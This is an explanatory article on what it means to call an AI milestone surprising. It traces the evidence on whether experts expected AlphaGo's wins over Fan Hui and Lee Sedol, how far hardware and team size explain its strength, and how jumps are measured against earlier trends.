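# Surprise and the judgement of AI breakthroughs: how experts assess whether a milestone was unexpected

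## What does it mean to call an AI result surprising?

A milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated task or score that marks an advance in the field when an AI system first achieves it, such as beating the world chess champion or writing a school essay that would earn a high mark. After each milestone, experts offer opinions on whether it was surprising. These opinions matter because a result that came ten years earlier than forecast suggests that other forecasts may also be too slow. Yet experts regularly disagree about the same milestone, partly because they mean different things by "surprising".

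The standard case is AlphaGo, a program that Google's AI company DeepMind built to play Go, a board game that is much harder for computers than chess. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the victory over Lee came "a decade before many experts thought possible". But a blogger named Irpan, who had spent two semesters studying the search method behind earlier Go programs, found AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising" after the news of the Fan Hui match.

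Both men can be right. They were talking about different matches, and Hassabis was reporting what many experts had expected, while Irpan was reporting his own expectation after reading a paper on Go that DeepMind had released in December 2014.

### Five different judgements

Irpan's remark contains two judgements, that AlphaGo was impressive and that it was not surprising. People commonly conflate five such judgements, each based on comparing the result with something different.

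| Judgement | What the speaker compares the result with |
|---|---|
| Surprising | What a given person or group expected beforehand |
| Impressive | How hard the thing was to do |
| Exciting | The possibilities that it opens |
| Significant | What would have happened afterwards without it |
| Discontinuous | The earlier trend, with the jump counted in years of progress at the earlier rate |

The reactions to the Fan Hui match that Conn (2016) collected in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* show this mixture. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that AI researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". Stuart Russell of Berkeley called the result very impressive, but could not yet say whether it was as big an event as the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bart Selman, another AI researcher, found it exciting because it combined a learning method with a search method. He thought AlphaGo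 was a more significant technical advance than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, but that Deep Blue was still ahead in absolute performance because it had beaten the world's best human player and AlphaGo had not. All three admired AlphaGo, but only Rossi's remark is about whether the result was expected.

Deep Blue was impressive but not very significant. Its makers combined more than 8,000 factors of chess knowledge with immense computing power, but the technology turned out to be useful for chess and not much else, as Nielsen pointed out in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (2016). Nielsen complained that commentators on AlphaGo kept citing the difficulty of Go and the ten years that experts had expected to wait, although neither fact showed whether the methods had wider uses. He thought the methods did have wider uses, because neural networks (mathematical models with millions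 of adjustable parameters) were learning something like intuition in many fields. Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, judged the victory over Lee impressive but relatively narrow. Knowing exactly when experts had expected AlphaGo's win would not have settled this disagreement.

Some results open possibilities without raising any score. DeepMind's 2014 paper described a neural network that chose a Go move in a few milliseconds, without searching through later positions. It did not beat existing programs, but Irpan felt from then on that computer Go lacked only a way to combine such a network with search without using too much computing power. AlphaGo did that, and Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, thought it an impressive achievement but doubted that it was a sudden one, given the hardware, data and effort behind it.

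An AI result can surprise people without breaking from the previous trend, and a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek may be an example. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. The figure challenged assumptions about what such models cost, and technology shares plunged, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs the American competitor Anthropic, argued that the cost of a given quality of model falls about fourfold a year, so matching the leading American models of a year earlier should cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged DeepSeek's model to be worse than those models by a factor of about two, so a training cost about eight times lower would be "totally normal", as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. The fourfold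 rate is Amodei's own estimate, and he had a commercial interest in the conclusion. If he is right, DeepSeek's model surprised investors and had large consequences for them, but it followed the existing trend and opened no new technical possibility.

Slow progress can also be surprising. In 2016 AI researchers were 90% sure that within six years a program could beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. Alexander noted in *Through a Glass Darkly* that no program had done so by 2023. Going by the researchers' answers, the lack of progress was a surprise, but it is hard to see how it was impressive, exciting or significant.

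### How forecasters write an expectation down

People can say after an event that they did or did not expect it, but checking the claim requires a forecast, such as a probability, a date or a score, recorded before the outcome was known. Much of the evidence on AI comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project. In 2016 the project asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones. One version of the questions asked how many years it would take until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that AI could do the task. Levermore (2023) lists the answers for Angry Birds as two, four and six years.

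The 50% figure is the forecaster's median, the date that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. The 10% and 90% figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the event comes before the 10th or after the 90th, it came earlier or later than the forecaster thought likely. People also use "median" for the middle answer of a group. Levermore's four years is a median in both senses, since it is the middle answer among researchers asked when the chances would be even.

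A forecaster is calibrated if events they consider x% likely happen about x% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who says "90%" on ten occasions will be wrong about once. A single miss like Angry Birds therefore cannot show that the researchers were overconfident, although we can score how surprising a single outcome was, for instance in bits.

It also matters who is forecasting. A domain expert, here usually an AI researcher, has professional knowledge of the subject. A superforecaster, in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term, has an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, usually on politics and economics. A person can have either skill without the other. The largest AI Impacts survey reached 2,778 researchers in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues warn that these respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting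 skill.

Many forecasts concern a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of graded problems for comparing AI systems. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take an expert hours or days to solve. Other forecasts concern much larger and vaguer milestones. The best known is high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

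### Surprising to whom, when and under what description

Recorded forecasts show that an AI result is surprising only relative to what someone expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey about the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. A solution before 2040 would give the second group more reason to be surprised than the first. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that the shock over DeepSeek came from people who had not been following the technology closely and had missed many of the previous steps. But he gave this explanation afterwards, and a claim to have been unsurprised needs a recorded forecast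 to support it as much as a claim to have been surprised does.

Whether a result is surprising can depend as much on when a forecast was made as on who made it. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already above the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher figures. If the best score in December 2025 had still been 24%, it would have been higher than people who answered in early December 2024 expected, but lower than people who answered in January expected.

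Whether a result seems surprising also depends on how the milestone was described. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. If machines achieved both in 2060, they would be 13 years late by the first forecast and 56 years early by the second. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap.

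Even the method of combining answers can change whether a result counts as surprising. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top human players at poker. Alexander took the researchers' middle answer from the 2016 survey, which was also 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, fitted a curve to each researcher's answers from the same survey, combined the curves, and got an even chance of the milestone by the middle of 2021, about two years after it happened.

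A person may also expect one feature of a result and not another. AlphaGo's timing surprised Rossi. The president of the British Go Association, whom Brundage quotes, remarked on the size of the improvement, a "large, sudden jump in strength". Irpan had expected the result in general, but the method surprised him. He had assumed that the whole improvement came from search, then read that one of AlphaGo's networks, playing without search, won 85% of its games against the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network of that kind had won 11%. The difference came from letting the network play against itself, and he called this "huge". DeepSeek was surprising for its cost and, if Amodei is right, even more for who built it. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison reproduces, Amodei says the difference this time was that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was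 Chinese.

### Feasible, achieved and made public

Many forecasts are ambiguous about whether a milestone is reached when a laboratory could do the task or when one has publicly done it. In the AI Impacts surveys, a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not any laboratory would. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues instead asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public, because an outsider can check that more easily.

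A milestone can be reached before the public learns of it. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui behind closed doors in London in October 2015, but the world learned of it on 27 January 2016, when DeepMind published its paper and Hassabis (2016) described the match in *AlphaGo*. For about three months, an outsider would have marked the milestone as unmet. Levermore had the same difficulty when he scored the 2016 survey. A task that has been done was feasible, but a task may also be feasible if nobody has done it, or if a laboratory has done it without announcing it. His count of milestones reached is therefore probably too low.

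Comparisons between surveys have the same problem. In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that it would be feasible for AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, researchers gave an even chance that an AI would actually have written one by 2034. Zhang and colleagues could conclude that opinion had moved, because the date was earlier even though the 2019 condition was harder to meet. For Angry Birds, the date went from 2020 to 2022, which might mean that researchers had become more pessimistic, or only that they were allowing for a delay between a task becoming feasible and an AI actually doing it.

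Reaching a milestone depends on someone deciding to attempt it, so a forecaster who guesses wrongly about whether anyone will try can seem to have misjudged the difficulty. Alexander counts Angry Birds as the one milestone that the 2016 researchers got wrong at 90% confidence. *BamBirds Flying High* (2018), a University of Bamberg announcement, reports that a team of students came second in that year's competition for programs that play the game. The university's team won the following year, but *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* (Wolter, 2019) said that beating human champions would still take some time. If a student team can win the contest, the richest laboratories have probably not spent a year of work on it. The researchers had been asked about feasibility, and a large laboratory may have been able to reach the milestone on time but had other priorities.

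Someone who expected a ten-year wait for Go may have judged the game's difficulty quite well for the teams then working on it, but not foreseen that a company would take it up on DeepMind's scale. Most earlier Go programs came from small teams, while DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo and used far more computing power than any previous Go program had reported using. Brundage mentions a gathering of game-AI experts, about a year before the announcement, who generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. He proposed that forecasters regularly publish ranges for different levels of effort, data and hardware. Readers could then check what a forecaster had expected of a team of two and of a team of twenty, and see which guess was wrong.

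## Did experts expect AlphaGo to win?

Some experts expected a program to beat the best Go players within a few years, and others expected it to take ten years or more. Nobody surveyed them properly before AlphaGo won. The evidence consists of a few dated forecasts, predictions from two forecasting websites, and what people said after hearing the news.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are far too many possible continuations for a program to find the best move by checking them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game, compared with about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves per game in chess.

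Chess programs search a limited number of moves ahead and score the positions they reach, largely by counting the pieces. Nobody had found a good way to score a Go position, because the value of a stone depends on all the other stones on the board. From 2006, Go programs instead rated a move by playing many random games to the end after it and counting the wins. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, made them as good as strong amateurs. AlphaGo combined it with two neural networks, one to pick out promising moves and one to estimate who would win from a given position.

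AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, although Fan won two of five informal games played with less thinking time. Fan was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9. Lee Sedol was much stronger, and had been the top player in the world over the previous decade. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul, deciding the match by winning the first three games. *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human* (Morris, 2016) called the victory "a decisive step forward for artificial intelligence".

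### Forecasts from before the win

Seven people gave a view on when a program would beat the best human players, and their answers differ by more than eighty years.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | A hundred years, maybe longer | 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | Within ten years | 2017 or earlier |
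| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Four years, if the trend continued | 2015 |
| Early 2014 | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | "Maybe ten years" | 2024 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | About a decade, if the trend continued | 2024 |
| 2014 | Jonathan Schaeffer, games researcher | Plausibly soon | None given |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, games researcher | Five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

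Hut made his forecast to the *New York Times* in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quoted it after AlphaGo's win 18 years later. He was a Go enthusiast but not an AI researcher. His remark is evidence of how hard Go seemed in 1997, but not of what experts thought in 2015.

Hsu predicted the date correctly but not the method. He expected a champion Go program to use brute force, as Deep Blue had, and thought Monte Carlo methods would play no significant role in beating the best humans. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search and evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. His prediction of the date may therefore have been partly lucky.

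Yamashita's forecast was only a year early. According to Brundage, Yamashita took the trend in the strength of Go programs up to 2011 and extended it to the level of the best humans. Progress then slowed for a few years. Brundage thinks that if Yamashita had repeated the exercise in early 2015, he would probably have predicted a later date, and that a new burst of progress just before the AlphaGo announcement would have made the predicted date earlier again.

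Bostrom also extrapolated from a trend, writing in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and "might" beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued. He did not say how likely he thought the rate was to continue. Someone who already knew about AlphaGo's win used a similar rate to get an earlier date. This calculation starts with the program Zen at 5 dan in 2012 and assumes it improves by one stone a year, a stone being a free move given to the weaker player. The best human was less than five stones ahead, because professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones, so Zen would catch up in about 2017, give or take one or two years.

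Coulom's forecast matters most, because he was a leading specialist and journalists later relied on him. He had invented Monte Carlo tree search, and his program Crazy Stone had just beaten a Japanese professional, Norimoto Yoda, with a four-stone head start. A writer for *Wired* asked him when a machine would win without a head start. Coulom answered "I think maybe ten years", but added that he did not like to make predictions. He gave no probability, so it is hard to tell how surprised he would have been by a win after two years.

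Irpan pointed out in Coulom's defence that he was also speaking before DeepMind's paper of December 2014. That paper changed what specialists thought was possible. Huang (2014) announced it, under the title *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, on a mailing list for people who write Go programs. Yamashita called the results "Incredible!" Another programmer, Erik van der Werf, found them impressive enough to seem "a bit suspicious", and asked whether the game could really be that simple. A third wrote that the age of neural networks had arrived, and others discussed adding such networks to their own programs. So people who built Go programs could see how one might come to beat a professional ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan, although those who replied did not say when they expected it to happen.

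Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved one form of poker, gave his answer after that paper had appeared. Brundage asked him at an AI conference in 2015 how long it would take for a program to become better at Go than any human, but published the answer only in March 2016, after Fan's defeat. Brundage also wrote that he and others had disputed Coulom's pessimism on Twitter well before the announcement. These are the clearest signs that some experts expected an early win, though we know of Bowling's answer only from Brundage's report of their conversation.

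### The poll of 2012

People sometimes cite a poll in which none of 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, expected a program to win at Go within ten years. The poll took place in June 2012 at a meeting marking the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. A moderator asked a panel when computers would master Go, then asked the audience for a show of hands, calling out numbers of years in steps of ten. Only one person spoke up for less than ten years, and the audience laughed.

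The claim about the 33 winners does not hold up. Roughly that many were due to attend the meeting, but nobody counted their votes separately from the rest of the audience's. Many people seem never to have raised a hand. People also apparently interpreted the numbers differently. When the moderator said "90 years", some took him to mean "about 90 years from now" and others "within 90 years". A fair number raised their hands at "10 years", and some of them may have meant ten years or sooner.

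The audience had also just heard a warning against optimism from Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess. He told them that at a chess event around 1980, everyone except him had been far too hopeful about when a computer would beat the world champion. (His own forecast had been 2011, and Deep Blue won in 1997.) He then gave a very pessimistic view of Go. The poll is reasonable evidence that these distinguished computer scientists tended to expect a long wait, but they had little time to think, and there is no sign that many of them knew much about computer Go.

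### How one guess became "experts predicted"

DeepMind started the claim that AlphaGo was a decade early. On 27 January 2016, Hassabis and his colleague David Silver wrote on Google's research blog that experts, whom they did not name, had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat an elite professional. Hassabis left the claim out of a similar post on Google's main blog the same day.

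The scientific paper by Silver and colleagues does cite sources for its statement that people had believed the feat to be "at least a decade away". They are a 2000 article by Schaeffer, a 2002 article by Martin Müller, and the 2014 *Wired* article. The two older articles are poor support because the win came in 2015, so anyone who thought in 2000 or 2002 that it was at least a decade away was right.

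DeepMind cited Schaeffer's view from 2000, but he had since changed his mind. In 2014, he, Müller and a colleague wrote *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They reported that progress had slowed over the past few years, but believed that programs would eventually play as well as the best humans. A note at the end adds that Schaeffer now found it plausible that this would happen soon, although ten years earlier he had thought it would not happen in his lifetime.

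In the *Wired* article, only Coulom gave a new date, and he said "maybe ten years", not "at least ten years". The article's writer, a professor of philosophy and religion, thought even ten years might prove too optimistic. Big Think, a website that summarised the article before AlphaGo was publicly known, merged the two views into "Experts predict that computer dominance in Go remains at least 10 years out".

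DeepMind's wording also made the predicted date seem later. Ten years from Coulom's interview would have been 2024, so by his guess AlphaGo beat Lee about eight years early. A reader who saw "at least another 10 years" in January 2016 would naturally have thought of 2026.

The claim then spread quickly, though none of the sources below cited a new forecast. *MIT Technology Review* reported in a headline that Google's AI had mastered Go "a Decade Earlier Than Expected", and *Wired* quoted Coulom's forecast again. In *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, Oremus (2016) found it "a little terrifying" to compare the win with the *Wired* article from less than two years before. Conn wrote that most AI researchers had expected to wait close to a decade. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said experts in the field had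 thought the win was ten years away.

Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on computer Go, and argued that claims that experts expected a long wait rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". His own examples of optimists are also a small selection, so they don't show that most experts expected an early win. But the only recorded forecasts behind the claim that AlphaGo won "a decade early" are a guess by Coulom and a conditional extrapolation by Bostrom, and DeepMind cited only Coulom's.

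### Why 20% for 2016 was not a forecast of a long wait

Forecasting websites provide better records, but only for short periods. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan but before the public knew. People who later looked up the question's history put users' early forecast at about 20%. The forecast rose sharply after DeepMind's announcement and ended at 90%, with 131 people taking part.

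The announcement clearly surprised these forecasters, but a probability of 20% for a single year does not imply that they had thought a win was far off. Bowling's answer, "five years at most", also comes to 20% for each year if we spread the probability evenly over the five.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that, in any year, there is a 20% chance of a first win if no program has won before. The chance of no win in two years is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance of a win reaches 50% after a little more than three years and about 89% after ten. A forecaster who also gives every year the same chance, but reaches 50% only after ten years, would give the first year just 7%.

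The Metaculus question did not cover later years, so we cannot know which of these views its users held. They may also have thought the probability of a win differed from year to year. Still, a 20% chance fits an expected wait of a few years better than a wait of ten.

### Forecasts for the match with Lee Sedol

After Fan's defeat, Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters, about three times the site's average. The question opened on 2 February, and AlphaGo became the favourite a week later. On 8 March, the day before the first game, its forecasters gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and Metaculus users gave it 64%. The final forecast on Good Judgment Open was 98%, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won at least two games.

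Some individuals were much more sceptical. One user of Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about an 8% chance of winning. Another user asked whether he would accept a bet that paid him $2 if Lee won and cost him $3 if AlphaGo won, which favoured anyone who put AlphaGo's chance below 40%. The sceptic called the odds a "no-brainer" but said he would not bet, remarking that the site was technically a game. His refusal shows that people do not always stake much on the forecasts they record.

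Go players tended to back Lee, who said he was confident that he could win. Huang (2016) announced Fan's defeat in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, on the same mailing list where he had presented the 2014 paper, and members discussed the coming match. One member passed on a summary of professionals' comments, in which Ke Jie, a world champion from China, gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance. The summary came from a blog comment, so this evidence is third-hand.

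Petr Baudiš, who co-wrote Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, said he would bet on Lee "any time" if Lee studied the weaknesses of computers. Programs like his were bad at long fights in which two groups of stones race to capture each other. Baudiš saw nothing in the paper that would fix this, and he thought Fan had not tested this weakness. Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, replied that AlphaGo had handled such a fight in its fourth game against Fan. He also said he was not allowed to reveal how strong the program had become since, so outsiders were judging a program that was five months out of date.

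The day before the match, Brundage gave AlphaGo "a very good chance", partly because Hassabis seemed confident and could compare the current version with the one from October.

In a debate years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, cited AlphaGo as an example of superforecasters failing on AI. He recalled that they had given it a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had agreed with them at the time. Another participant looked up the two websites and found the figures of 65% and 64%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on those sites, and that he was remembering superforecasters specifically. He could point to a comment by one superforecaster, but not to a figure for the group. Someone else suggested that he might have been thinking of the 20% on the earlier Metaculus question. If so, he was right that forecasters had been surprised, but what surprised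 them was the win over Fan, not the win over Lee.

### Who was surprised, and by what

Go programmers had expected neural networks to come to Go, but the size of the improvement amazed many of them. On the mailing list, Simon Lucas, a researcher at the University of Essex, struggled to think of another mature and strongly contested AI problem on which a new system had made "such a huge improvement over existing systems". David Fotland, who had been writing Go programs for decades, called it "a huge leap" and ranked it with the invention of Monte Carlo tree search.

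Ingo Althöfer, a mathematics professor, admitted that almost a year earlier he had advised a colleague not to make neural networks a central topic of a research proposal. He called this "the worst case so far" of his mathematical intuition failing him. Baudiš was astonished because he had assumed that such a result would need new kinds of neural network, and he was a little disappointed that DeepMind had managed with known ones. Hideki Kato, who worked on the rival program Zen, was not impressed and asked why people cared so much when the hardest kinds of position remained unsolved.

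These messages are good evidence that the writers were surprised, because they were specialists writing within days of the news to colleagues who knew the subject. Althöfer also mentions advice he had given in writing. But the messages are mostly about how strong AlphaGo was and how it worked, and they do not show what year the writers had expected such a result.

The evidence is thinner for AI researchers outside computer Go. Rossi's remark that the win came sooner than expected was about AI researchers in general. Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go in the next decade. She was also describing other people's expectations, a day after DeepMind published the same claim. Russell and Selman did not say what they had expected, but both changed their view of what would come next. Russell could no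 longer "predict with confidence that human supremacy will last much longer", and Selman thought that superhuman play was now quite likely within reach.

Irpan is the clearest case of someone who said he was not surprised. He compared research on a problem like Go to chipping away at a thick wall for years, with reporters noticing only when it falls. He wrote this the day after the announcement and had no earlier forecast to support it, so hindsight may have made the win look more obvious than it had been. Posts on the mailing list support him on one point, since other specialists had reacted to the 2014 paper as he said he had. But he had expected someone to combine neural networks with search eventually, which is a weaker expectation than a win over a professional in 2015.

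Yudkowsky thought at the time that AlphaGo was a big deal for AI in general. In a discussion of Hassabis's announcement on the forum LessWrong, critics took him to mean that neural networks had captured a "keystone, foundational aspect" of intelligence. One critic replied that this argument "proves too much", because people could have said the same about search when computers won at chess, and those methods then failed at Go. Others thought Go was too unlike most human tasks to reveal much, because both players can see the whole board and chance plays no part. A defender answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for the rest of thinking, so a method that had gone from recognising images to winning at Go might soon do well at almost anything.

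Go professionals probably had the biggest surprise in March, when Lee lost, although the evidence for their expectations is Lee's confidence and a few second-hand remarks. The forecasting crowds were surprised in January but much less so in March, when they already thought AlphaGo was likely to win. AlphaGo arrived earlier than many people in AI and Go expected, but the claim that it arrived ten years early rests mainly on Coulom, who said "maybe" and told his interviewer that he did not like making predictions.

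## How much of AlphaGo's jump came from computing power, data and effort?

AlphaGo was much stronger than earlier Go programs, but it also had more computing power and a larger team behind it. Brundage argued in March 2016, the day before the match with Lee Sedol, that people should allow for these differences before calling AlphaGo a sudden advance. They explain part of its lead, though probably not all of it.

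### The same hardware, data and staff

A new program can beat older ones because its method is better, or because its makers had more hardware, data or people. To find out how much the method contributed, researchers would have to give the older programs the same hardware, the same data and an equally large development team. The method would account for any lead that remained.

Nobody ran this experiment for Go, so Brundage had to estimate. In his 2015 workshop paper *Modeling Progress in AI*, he had argued that models of AI progress should treat hardware as a separate variable. He also thought a field has several records at once, such as the best result by a small team with little computing power and the best result by a large team with a lot of it. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone held something like the small-team record, while AlphaGo set a large-team one.

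Brundage used Elo ratings, which predict game results from the difference between two players' ratings. Under the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their games. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, 400 points about 91%, and 800 points about 99%.

DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, and the table compares some of them with rival programs. A CPU is a general-purpose processor, and a GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks.

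| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 | None | High amateur |
| Facebook's darkforest, largest version | 8 | 64 | About 5 dan amateur |
| AlphaGo, smallest reported version | 48 | 1 | About 2,200 Elo, slightly above Crazy Stone |
| AlphaGo, main single-machine version | 48 | 8 | Low professional |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 | Well over 3,000 Elo |

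The versions of AlphaGo used the same basic method, so Brundage concluded that hardware alone had raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. On the smallest hardware, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen.

Brundage also thought DeepMind's comparison left out recent progress by its rivals. Zen19X briefly reached 7 dan on an online Go server in January 2016, reportedly because its makers had added neural networks. Darkforest had gained two or three dan in a few months, with only one or two people working on it.

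DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, including David Silver and Aja Huang, who both knew a great deal about computer Go. Brundage compared the effort with IBM's on Deep Blue. He would have found AlphaGo more significant if DeepMind had achieved the same result by simply applying its existing program for Atari games to Go.

### How far hardware explains the lead

The large cluster of computers mattered less than it seems from these figures. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), running AlphaGo on a cluster added only about 200 Elo points. The full range was at least 800 points, so about 600 must have come from differences between the single-machine versions. The smallest of these had one GPU and the main one had eight. AlphaGo needed several GPUs to play well, but it could play at a professional level without hundreds of them.

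Darkforest is also evidence against the hardware explanation. Its largest version had eight times as many GPUs as the single-machine AlphaGo, yet it played at an amateur level. It had fewer CPUs, so the comparison is not exact. Brundage thought the best comparison would be with darkforest on equivalent hardware, but the program was offline after AlphaGo's victory. AlphaGo's larger team may explain much of the gap, because more people could develop and test more ideas.

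Over the longer history of computer Go, hardware seems to have contributed about as much as everything else together. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the strength of Go programs with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points on average, and differences in computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% in chess. These figures may overstate hardware's contribution, since newer programs tended to have both faster computers and better methods. Thompson and colleagues respond that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results.

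Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts' surveys, used a different method in 2013. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she estimated how much chess and Go programs gained from each doubling of hardware, and credited all other improvement to software. Across six fields, she found that better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. But the improvement she credited to software also includes the effects of more data and staff, which Brundage wanted to separate from the effects of better algorithms.

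### Extending the trend to Lee Sedol

Brundage also used the hardware figures to forecast AlphaGo's rating in the match with Lee. DeepMind had given AlphaGo two seconds per move in its hardware tests, but in the match it would have closer to five minutes, or about 150 times as long. Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against its number of GPUs, treated the extra time as extra hardware, and extended the line. It reached about 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

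In this forecast, Brundage assumed that additional computing power would keep raising AlphaGo's rating at about the same rate. He acknowledged that it might help less at higher levels of skill, but thought a naive model was often better than none. On its own, the calculation implied a roughly even match. He was more optimistic about AlphaGo's chances, partly because he also expected DeepMind to have improved its algorithms.

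AlphaGo won four of the five games. A player who wins 80% of games is about 240 points stronger than the opponent, but five games are far too few for a reliable rating. We also can't use the result to check Brundage's assumption, because DeepMind had changed the program as well as giving it more time.

### Measuring the jump in years

Another way to judge whether AlphaGo was a sudden advance is to compare it with the earlier trend. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers choose a measure of progress, work out its past rate of improvement, and calculate how many years the new result would have taken at that rate. They then subtract the years that actually passed.

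Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new invention has now raised it to 800. The increase of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. Its researchers also judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to count as a departure from it.

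AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of the 38 trends it lists. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so such jumps are probably rarer in technology generally. Go is not among the completed cases, although *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts calling the jump in Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, "particularly important" to check.

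Researchers can make this adjustment when they have good records, as they do for chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association tests chess programs against one another on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the best rating on the association's list jumped by about four years' progress in 2008. The association had started using faster computers at the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists whose hardware had not changed also showed a large jump, but it was about 120 points smaller. So the new computers probably accounted for about 120 points and the new program for the rest.

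Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a rough calculation of this kind for Go in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and the best had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012. By his count, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, which put it at most a year ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed one of those stones to additional computing power during play, and without it AlphaGo was roughly on schedule.

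Christiano got a different result for AlphaGo Zero, the version DeepMind announced in October 2017. DeepMind's ratings put it about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and he took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year. At that rate the improvement would have taken 16 years, but it took five, so it came 11 years early. He thought that the hardware used during play explained at least two of those years, and that ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. His final guess was still that it came about ten years early. If he is right, AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead of the trend than the program that beat Fan.

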